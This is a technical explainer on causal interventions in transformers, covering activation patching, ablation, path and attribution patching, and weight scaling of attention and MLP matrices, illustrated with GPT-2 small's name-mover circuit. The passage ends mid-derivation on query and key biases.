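# Activation patching and weight scaling as causal interventions in transformers

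## The parts of a transformer and two ways to intervene on them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Nobody decides in advance what any group of those numbers will do, so researchers have to find out after training. They usually do this by changing one part of the network and measuring how the output changes.

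Researchers intervene on a part of a transformer in two main ways. Activation patching takes a value that the part computed on one text and inserts it while the network processes another. Weight scaling multiplies the part's stored numbers by a factor, which can be zero, and then runs the altered network. They tend to draw the same kind of conclusion from both methods, that the part matters for a particular behaviour. But the two methods change different things, and understanding the difference requires some knowledge of the network's internals. A component is any part that researchers can intervene on separately, most often an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

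### One token's way through a layer

The correct next word after the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, is roughly 80% accurate on prompts of this form.

The network first looks up the embedding of the last token, "to", which is a vector of $d$ numbers. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each token position has its own residual stream, a running vector to which every component adds its output. This description of a transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and the formulas below follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

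A decoder layer begins by normalising a copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Some models, such as Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

The attention heads come next. Each has four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ multiplies the vector at "to", and the key matrix $W_K$ multiplies the vector at every position up to and including "to". The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ fixes the attention weight:

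$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, and the softmax turns the raw matches into positive numbers that sum to one. These weights settle where the head takes information from. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ settle what it adds to the stream at "to":

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

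In GPT-2 small, a few "name-mover heads" are responsible for much of the model's prediction of "Mary" on the John and Mary prompt. At the position of "to", these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and add vectors that raise its score.

After a second normalisation, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward block) processes each position separately. Its input matrix produces one number per neuron, a nonlinear function $g$ transforms each number, and the output matrix converts the results back into a vector of width $d$. The block's output is a sum over neurons, $\sum_u n_u w_{\text{out},u}$, where $n_u = g(x\, w_{\text{in},u})$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $w_{\text{out},u}$ is the fixed direction that the neuron adds to the stream.

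The same sequence repeats in every layer. At the end the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last state of the stream into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns logits into probabilities. Since every component only ever adds to the stream, the logits at the last position are themselves a sum:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathrm{head}\, W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \mathrm{MLP}\, W_U + x W_U$$

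where $x$ is the embedding. It is tempting to read a component's importance straight off its term in this sum, but there are two reasons for caution. The formula leaves out normalisation, whose divisor depends on everything in the stream at once, so the terms are not quite independent. And each term counts only what a component contributes directly. A head in the third layer also changes the input of every later layer, and that indirect influence appears in other components' terms. (The single stream is also no longer universal: *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studies a model that carries several in parallel.)

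### Parameters and activations

The matrices and the learned scale and shift in the normalisation are parameters. Once training ends, they stay the same for every input text. Activations are the values the network computes from a particular text, including the residual stream, queries and keys, head outputs, and neuron activations.

Attention weights are activations too, despite their name, because the network computes them separately for each prompt. For example, the weight from "to" onto "Mary" exists only in prompts that contain "Mary". In "weight scaling", "weight" means a parameter. Neuron $u$ has parameters $w_{\text{in},u}$ and $w_{\text{out},u}$ and activation $n_u$.

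Overwriting an activation affects only one run of the network, and an experimenter can choose to overwrite it at a single token position. Changing a parameter affects every position in all later runs.

### Why observation is not enough

A common way to study a network without intervening on it is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from an activation. If the probe succeeds, the activation carries information about the property, but the network may not use that information.

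*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network adds three integers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, which could wrongly suggest that the network first adds two numbers and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), the first unit is 3 and the output is 6. When that unit is overwritten with 9, the value it takes on (4, 5, 6), the output stays at 6. If the network really used the unit as a running sum, the output would become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

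Networks are unusually well suited to this kind of test. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a medical researcher can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug, whereas anyone can run the same sentence through a model twice and change a single value the second time. The test shows only whether the output changes when one particular value replaces another, so the result depends heavily on the choice of replacement.

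### The interventions and the number to watch

The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt above, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names from a general increase in the logits of names. The logit difference also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Vig and colleagues used the ratio itself. In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The corresponding logit differences are about −2.0 and +2.6.

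Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run (the receiver) with its activation from another (the donor). The network then recomputes everything downstream of the patch, and everything upstream stays the same. For example, we can create a donor prompt by changing the second "John" in the original prompt to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. We save one head's output at "to" from the donor run, insert it into the run on the original prompt, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

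The donor determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take "The Colosseum is in" as the receiver. With "The Louvre is in" as donor, patching finds components that deal with the landmark. With an Italian version of the same sentence it finds components that deal with the language of the prompt, and may miss the landmark altogether. (Which of the two runs should be the donor, and how to score the result, are questions of protocol with complications of their own.)

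Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) complain in *Causal Abstraction* that some researchers reserve "activation patching" for swaps between runs, while others also use it for ablation or arbitrary changes to a hidden vector. Comparing activation patching with weight scaling requires the narrow sense, which is copying a value from another run.

Ablation aims to destroy the information in a component's output, much as a lesion study in neuroscience disables a region of the brain. It comes in three common forms:

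- Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. The name-mover head adds nothing to the stream.
- Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset. The head adds whatever it adds on average across many sentences of the same form with other names in them.
- Resample ablation replaces the output with its value on another randomly chosen input. The head adds what it computed for a sentence in which, say, Alice and Bob went to the store and Charlie gave away the drink.

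Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, treat all three as one operation that differs only in the substitute value. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for most activations. If a component adds nearly the same vector on every input, later layers have only ever operated with that vector present, and zero ablation removes it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the John and Mary task, reports noisy results from zero ablation and uses mean ablation instead. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the dataset used to compute the mean. The study therefore averaged over prompts in which no name occurs twice, to remove the information that "John" is repeated, and averaged within each sentence template, to preserve the grammar. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* prefers resampling to both zero and mean ablation.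 Resample ablation is activation patching with a randomly chosen donor input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that experimenters often leave such choices implicit, although results depend on them.

Weight scaling multiplies some or all of a component's parameters by a factor $\lambda$. For example, multiplying the name-mover head's $W_O$ by 0.5 halves what the head adds at every position of every text. Output scaling instead multiplies the component's output activation by $\lambda$ and leaves its parameters unchanged. For $W_O$, the two are equivalent if there is no bias term, because $x W_V(\lambda W_O) = \lambda(x W_V W_O)$, and with $\lambda = 0$ both zero-ablate the head at all positions. They are not equivalent for $W_Q$ or $W_K$, because these matrices affect the output through the softmax.

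"Weight scaling" is not a standard term. Much of the relevant work uses the terms masking, gating, knockout or pruning, and a good part of it scales outputs rather than weights.

### Two lineages

The two methods were developed to answer different questions. Scaling came first, in work on how much of a transformer can be removed. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask variable and set the variables to zero one at a time. In a translation model, only 8 of the 96 encoder self-attention heads changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed individually, and half of those 8 removals improved it. They also ranked heads by how sharply the model's loss responds to a small change in the mask, which is in effect output scaling with $\lambda$ close to 1. In the same month, Voita, Talbot and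 colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each head a trainable gate and penalised open gates. They removed 38 of 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, the standard score for machine translation. However, the encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could have learned to do what the removed heads had done. The result shows that the network can work without those heads, but not that they had no effect before they were removed.

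Patching comes from the study of causes in statistics. Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis, which separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. In the textbook case, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables and tested which of them carry gender bias from the word "nurse" to the pronoun. Geiger and colleagues arrived at nearly the same operation while testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Their interchange intervention swaps an internal value between two inputs and compares the output with what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Then Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added noise to the embedding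 of a subject such as "The Space Needle", which damages the model's recall of "Seattle", and restored single activations to see which brought the answer back. They called this causal tracing. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one state in the middle of the network, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. They then edited the parameters of an MLP in that region, assuming that a weight change should work in a place where an activation matters.

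That assumption, or something like it, is now part of how the field weighs evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, asks researchers to show that patching restores a behaviour and ablation destroys it before they claim to have found its mechanism. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, argues that current practice has no rule for when the two should agree, and proves for a simplified network that they measure different quantities. The effect of a patch depends on the difference between what a component contributes on two inputs, while the effect of removing the component through its weights depends on everything it contributes on one input. A head that adds the same large vector to both prompts would therefore look irrelevant under patching but could look indispensable under removal. For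 which components and pairs of inputs should patching and weight scaling give the same answer?

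## How activation patching is done and what its score means

We need to know what a patching score measures before we can say whether patching and weight scaling should agree. The score comes from three runs of one model on two prompts, and its meaning depends on which prompts are used and which run the activations are copied from and into.

### Three runs and a fraction

The clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behaviour under study, here "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt should differ from it in a single respect. Changing the second "John" to "Mary", as before, preserves the grammar, the number of tokens and everything before the change. One prompt serves as donor and the other as receiver. The experimenter then:

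1. runs the model on the donor prompt and stores its activations;
2. runs the model on the receiver prompt and records the logit difference;
3. runs the receiver prompt again, overwrites the output of one component with the stored value, and lets the network recompute everything downstream;
4. records the new logit difference, and repeats the third step for the next component.

Because the two prompts match closely, a patch has a large effect only if the patched component's activation depends on which name is repeated. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes a model as a mass of circuits, or sets of components that jointly carry out a task, with many circuits active on any given prompt. On the John and Mary prompt, some circuits encode that the text is English, others that a name should come next, and others that "John" is two to three times as common a word as "Mary". These circuits behave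 almost identically on both prompts, so copying their activations from one to the other has almost no effect.

The raw logit difference after a patch is hard to compare across prompts, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale it by the gap between the two unpatched runs. The result is the recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{receiver}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{receiver}}}$$

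Suppose the clean prompt is the donor, with a logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") of 3, and the corrupted prompt is the receiver, with a logit difference of −1. After the experimenter copies in one head's clean output, the logit difference is 1. The recovery is (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5, so patching this head closes half the gap. A recovery of 0 means that the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means that the patch alone restored the donor's score. Recovery can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the patched logit difference were −2, the recovery would be −0.25, which is typical of a head that shifts the output away from the right answer. GPT-2 small has at least two such heads, called "negative name-mover heads", which shift the output toward the wrong name.

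A middling recovery score does not by itself show that a patch supplied the relevant information. With the same numbers, a patch that wiped out the model's preference between the two names would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.25, although it supplied no information about who received the drink. Nanda points out that on a symmetric pair, where the logit difference runs from −x to x, setting all the logits to zero would "recover" half. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately to see whether the patch raised "Mary" or only lowered "John". In GPT-2 small, a fixed term in the final normalisation also favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, compared with a total logit difference of about 3. Running each pair again with the roles of the two prompts exchanged and averaging the results cancels this bias.

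Nanda patched the whole residual stream from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, a patch restored "Mary" only at the position of the second name. The effective position shifted around layers 7 and 8, and in later layers a patch worked only at the last token, "to". Patches before the second name did nothing because activations there are the same in both runs. Patches between the second name and the last token also had no effect. Information about the repeated name therefore moves directly from the second name to the last token within about two layers.

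The sweep shows where that information is, but not how the network uses it. Heads in layers 7 and 8 could be moving a signal that "John" is a repeat, or they could be copying the name "John" itself, with the repetition worked out later. The sweep would look the same in both cases. Other experiments support the first explanation. Duplicate-token heads detect the repetition at the second "John", and "S-inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 carry the result to the last token. This changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend to the other name.

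### Restoring and corrupting

That sweep copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They call the reverse noising. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The recovery formula works for both, but under noising a recovery of 1 means that the patch disrupted the behaviour as much as changing the prompt did.

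The two tests can disagree completely. For example, a component C might read from A and B, which are both on under the clean prompt and both off under the corrupted prompt.

| Circuit | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect, because B is still off | Breaks the behaviour |
| C = A OR B | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still on |

Denoising alone misses both A and B in the AND circuit, and noising alone misses both in the OR circuit. Either method detects C, because it comes after the gate.

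Both structures occur in GPT-2 small. A name-mover head resembles an AND gate because it attends to "Mary" only if its query carries information about which name is repeated and its keys carry information about which names occur and where. If the corrupted prompt contains entirely different names, restoring the query alone has little effect because the keys still belong to the wrong names. OR gates arise from redundancy, for example when a backup head can take over from a head that the experimenter has corrupted.

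A component may therefore contain the relevant information even if a denoising patch there leaves the output unchanged. In an AND gate, A contains exactly the relevant information but has no effect when patched on its own. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, gives the common reading of such a null result, that the information "was encoded elsewhere". That reading holds for an OR gate but not for an AND gate.

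Components that pass a denoising test are sufficient to restore the answer, but they are only a cross-section of the circuit, and a late enough cross-section may leave out nearly everything that produced the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's contribution in the clean run, so restoring it makes the head's corrupted output irrelevant.

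### An indirect effect relative to one alternative

Causal mediation analysis has names for what the two directions estimate. Write $a$ for the clean prompt, $a'$ for the corrupted one, and $Y(a)$ for the logit difference on the clean prompt. $M(a)$ is the activation of component $M$ on that prompt, and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the logit difference when the model processes the corrupted prompt with $M$ fixed at its clean value. As Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show, denoising estimates the pure indirect effect and noising the natural indirect effect:

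$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \qquad\qquad \text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

(Some authors, following Judea Pearl, use "natural indirect effect" for the first of these, so the label alone does not reveal the direction.) Both are indirect effects because they isolate the influence that a change of prompt has on the output by way of $M$. The difference between them is an interaction term:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

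If $Y$ is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not, component A in the AND circuit has a PIE of 0, an NIE of 1 and an interaction of +1. In the OR circuit, these values are 1, 0 and −1. The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt.

The difference between a head's denoising and noising scores can be nearly as large as the denoising score itself. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs, with corrupted prompts that used three different names so that no name was repeated. Restoring the clean output of the name-mover head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) in a corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting the same head in a clean run (noising) lowered it by only 0.294. L9H9 ranks first of all heads by denoising and twelfth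 by noising. The nine heads that detect and relay the repetition show the opposite pattern. All nine are among the top 26 heads (the size of the published circuit) by noising, but only one is by denoising.

The interaction shrinks as the two prompts become more similar. For a smooth network it equals $\delta_M^{\top}\bar{H}\,\delta_B$, where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the downstream computation. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the two effects simply add. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, the two patching directions rank the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.919). With three different names the correlation falls to 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium to 0.15.

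The closest available pair of prompts is not always the best choice. With swapped names, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with the three-name prompts. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, and in this circuit they help register the repeated name. A swapped prompt still contains a repetition, so heads that respond to repetition itself behave much the same in both runs. Noising and denoising agree here partly because the experiment no longer tests the components on which they would disagree.

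The score is relative to one alternative input, so a component that contributes the same on both prompts scores zero, as with the Colosseum prompts.

Researchers usually average over many pairs so that the result depends less on any one of them, but they must choose what to average. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its mean noising effect. They note that a component may matter a great deal on one prompt, for instance because it responds to a particular name, and still have a low average. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) averages activations before patching. It takes a head's mean activation over many clean prompts, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", and patches it into a prompt whose word pairs are scrambled. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of "Dirty". Averaging removes most of the information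 about particular words, so a head scores high if its average activation identifies the task of finding antonyms.

Scores for single components also do not add up to the score for a group. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads increase the logit difference, since corrupting them alone lowers it by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the output toward the wrong name, a reversal that could not have been predicted from any single-head score. Corrupting them as well then raises the logit difference by 1.08.

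### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects every later component, so its score does not show which route the effect took. Suppose head A influences the output and head B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B merely amplifies or dampens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these two cases.

Path patching separates them by restricting the patch to one connection. The residual stream is a sum, so the experimenter can subtract A's receiver output from the input to B alone and add A's donor output in its place:

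$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B^{\text{receiver}} - A^{\text{receiver}} + A^{\text{donor}}$$

Every other component reads the unaltered stream. If the output changes, A influences it through B. If B is the unembedding, the patch measures A's direct effect on the logits. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced a somewhat more elaborate version, which holds the other attention heads fixed but recomputes the MLPs, so effects can still pass through them. The paper works backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that act on them directly and then the heads that feed those. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later extended the method to arbitrary sets of paths.

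Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, using prompts with swapped names and measuring the logit difference. They detected only one of the three name-mover heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads in the published circuit for indirect object identification. All the heads they detected were in that circuit, but they missed many of its other heads. They concluded that finding the full circuit also required path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

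Path patching also shows that, in the Nobel example, noising requires more intact connections than denoising. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring "Prize" back. To preserve the behaviour while corrupting everything else, the experimenter must also leave a third connection intact, from the head to the neuron.

The drawback is the amount of computation required. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and three times as many connections if the experimenter treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

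### Attribution patching

Even patching single components becomes impractical in large models, because each patch requires its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as an activation moves away from its receiver value:

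$$\widehat{\Delta} = \left(a^{\text{donor}} - a^{\text{receiver}}\right)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial LD}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a^{\text{receiver}}}$$

Here $a$ is the activation of a single component. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every patch. Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for GPT-2 XL, with a 100-token prompt and a separate patch for each head at each position. The method also works for paths, and he used it to estimate the connections between all pairs of heads. He found that one S-inhibition head, L8H6, reads from the induction and duplicate-token heads through its values and acts on the name movers through their queries, which largely matches the published circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes automated tools that select a circuit's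 connections in this way.

The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly with the patch. In GPT-2 small, this works well for head outputs but badly for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. One reason is normalisation: scaling the whole stream up or down leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero, but replacing the stream can change the logit difference a great deal.

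Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter, ranking all the components by their estimates and then running real patches on the highest. The real patches rule out unimportant components with high estimates, but important components with low estimates are never tested, so false negatives are the more serious error. The paper identifies two sources of them.

A gradient can greatly underestimate a patch's effect when attention is saturated. Suppose a head gives a token an attention weight of 0.01, and a patch to the key raises that token's score, the input to the softmax, by 5. The slope of the softmax at that point is about 0.01, so the gradient predicts a rise of about 0.05, but the weight actually rises to 0.60. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$,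 which is 4.6 here. The gradient at the starting point does not show this threshold.

The second source of error is cancellation. If a component raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. A 10% error in the indirect part turns −0.9 into −0.99, and the estimate drops to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* corrects each source of error separately. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from there on, which takes less compute than two forward passes. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Direct and indirect effects then no longer cancel in every estimate. Both corrections can still miss effects, so the paper adds a statistical check in which the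 experimenter patches random groups of the remaining components to obtain an upper limit on the largest missed effect. In tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

More recent work traces more of the error to the rest of the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) expands the error as a series whose leading term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the donor and receiver activations and $H$ is the curvature of the output score with respect to the patched activation. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The paper argues from this that repairs at the patched component, including AtP\*, are incomplete.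 That may be right, but the paper leaves AtP\* out of its main comparison because AtP\* works on different units. The softmax repair also targets queries and keys, where the problematic nonlinearity comes immediately after the patch.

The error in attribution patching varies widely by task. Zhang and Wang measured it as a share of the range of true effects, using the five most important components in each of 14 combinations of model and task. It was between 15% and 22% on the John and Mary task and between 42% and 69% on factual recall. L4H11, a head in GPT-2 small that detects duplicated names, ranks 7th by real patching and 27th by attribution patching. Adding the leading error term, which takes one more backward pass, moved it up to 12th. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same correction cut the error from 20% to 8% on the John and Mary task, but only from 53% to 51% on factual recall. The factual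 recall prompts were corrupted with a random word, a much cruder change than swapping two names. Even splitting the patch into five smaller steps barely improved the estimates.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes a remedy that takes less compute, which is to run a few real patches and use them to correct the remaining estimates. In its GPT-2 experiment, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

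## What multiplying a weight matrix changes inside the network

The effect of halving a weight matrix depends on where the matrix sits in the model. Some matrices write directly into the residual stream, so halving them halves their contribution. Others feed a softmax or another nonlinear function, where halving the matrix can leave a component nearly unchanged, alter what it responds to, or even strengthen its output.

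### The output matrix

A head first gathers a weighted mixture of values, $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V$, and then adds $z_i W_O$ to the stream. The factor can go in any of three places:

$$z_i(\lambda W_O) = (\lambda z_i)W_O = \lambda(z_i W_O)$$

Scaling the stored matrix, its input or its output by the same factor adds the same vector to the residual stream. Every later layer has the same inputs and weights in all three cases, so all later activations and the logits are also the same.

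Khemais proves the corresponding identity for projections, which remove the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions. Editing the output matrix and rerunning the network gives the same result as leaving the weights alone, replacing the component's output with its projected value, and recomputing everything downstream. The proof uses the fact that the activation entering the matrix comes from upstream, so editing the matrix can't change it, and the fact that applying the projection to the activation or to the matrix gives the same product. The result extends directly to scaling, because both facts still hold when multiplication by $\lambda$ replaces the projection.

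Khemais also compared the two routes on five small transformers trained on a synthetic recall task, with 400 held-out inputs for each. The largest gap was 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ logits, while the outputs had a typical size of 3.9 to 8.5 logits. Because the identity is already proven, the tiny gap mainly confirms that the code was right. In a control that could have exposed a mistake, estimating the removed directions from different data for the activation route alone raised the gap to as much as 6.6 logits.

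The equivalence depends on recomputing everything after the edit, which matters when an experiment removes several components together. Khemais also predicted the effect of such joint removals while holding later components at their values from the unedited run. In at least one configuration, the prediction differed from the edited network's output by more than 10 logits, because the later components in the edited network read a residual stream that lacks the earlier component's contribution.

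Software usually stacks the heads' output matrices into one matrix per layer, as Ferrando and colleagues note. To scale the name-mover head L9H9 in GPT-2 small, we therefore multiply only its 64 rows out of 768. GPT-2 also adds an output bias, a constant vector, once for the whole attention block. Setting every head's $W_O$ to zero leaves that vector in the stream, whereas zeroing the block's output activation removes it. The same is true of MLPs with an output bias.

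### The value matrix

The attention weights depend only on the queries and keys, so a head's output is also linear in the value matrix $W_V$. Without biases, multiplying $W_V$ by $\lambda$ has the same effect as multiplying $W_O$ by $\lambda$, and multiplying both scales the head's output by $\lambda^2$. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the two matrices as an exact symmetry pair, meaning that multiplying one by $c$ and the other by $1/c$ leaves the model's function unchanged.

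With a value bias $b_V$, each value is $x_j W_V + b_V$. The attention weights sum to one, so the bias passes through the head in full wherever the head attends:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O + b_V W_O$$

Scaling $W_V$ alone changes only the first term. At $\lambda = 0$ the head still adds the constant vector $b_V W_O$ at every position of every text. This differs from zero ablation, and also from mean ablation, because the head's average output normally includes something from the first term. Scaling the bias together with its matrix fixes this, as Kim states for all such pairs. GPT-2 has these biases. According to the Qwen3 report, as quoted in *The novelty exposed* (2026), Qwen3 dropped the query, key and value biases of Qwen2. Scaling $W_V$ to zero would therefore be a different intervention in Qwen2 than in Qwen3.

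Because of the symmetry, a large $W_V$ may be paired with a small $W_O$, so the size of $W_V$ means little by itself. A multiplicative factor avoids this problem, since two models that differ only by this rescaling respond identically to the same $\lambda$. That holds as long as the models aren't trained further. Kim rescaled matrix pairs reciprocally in a model with 123.8 million parameters, which barely changed its validation loss, and then resumed training. The final perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 3.78 higher than in the control, because the optimiser's steps were too small for the enlarged matrices and too large for the shrunken ones.

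### The query and key matrices

The query and key matrices determine how a head distributes its attention. Write $s_{i,j}$ for the attention score, the number that enters the softmax for position $i$ looking at position $j$. Multiplying either matrix by $\lambda$ multiplies every score of the head by $\lambda$, if we leave biases aside for the moment. For any two positions $j$ and $k$, the softmax then gives

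$$\log\frac{a_{i,j}}{a_{i,k}} = \lambda\,(s_{i,j} - s_{i,k})$$

A larger $\lambda$ concentrates attention on the highest-scoring token, and a smaller one spreads it out. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0. The table gives the share of attention that goes to the first token.

| $\lambda$ | Scaling $W_Q$ or $W_K$ | Scaling both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
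| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Multiplying both the query and key matrices by $\lambda$ multiplies the attention scores by $\lambda^2$. Halving both matrices therefore has the same effect on the scores as dividing one of them by four, and negating both leaves the scores unchanged.

At $\lambda = 0$ all the head's scores are equal, so it still adds the plain average of what it would copy from each position. The John and Mary prompt has 14 tokens, and at the final "to" each of them would receive 1/14 of the attention. "John" occurs twice, so it would receive twice as much as "Mary". A name-mover head that copied both names equally well would then slightly favour the wrong answer, where before it strongly favoured the right one. Setting $W_O$ to zero would instead ablate the head, removing its contribution altogether.

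How much a head responds to intermediate factors depends on how far apart its scores are. With scores of 20 and 0, halving $W_Q$ leaves more than 99.99% of the attention on the first token. Gaps that large are plausible. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the largest score of every head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 24 prompts. The maximum was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded 100. The paper identifies these as attention-sink heads, which put most of their attention on a token that carries little content, and traces their scores to the query and key biases.

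Those biases make matrix-only scaling less predictable. Let $q = x_i W_Q$ and $k = x_j W_K$ be the query and key before their biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$. Apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score is

$$(q + b_Q)(k + b_K)^{\top} = qk^{\top} + q b_K^{\top} + b_Q k^{\top} + b_Q b_K^{\top}$$

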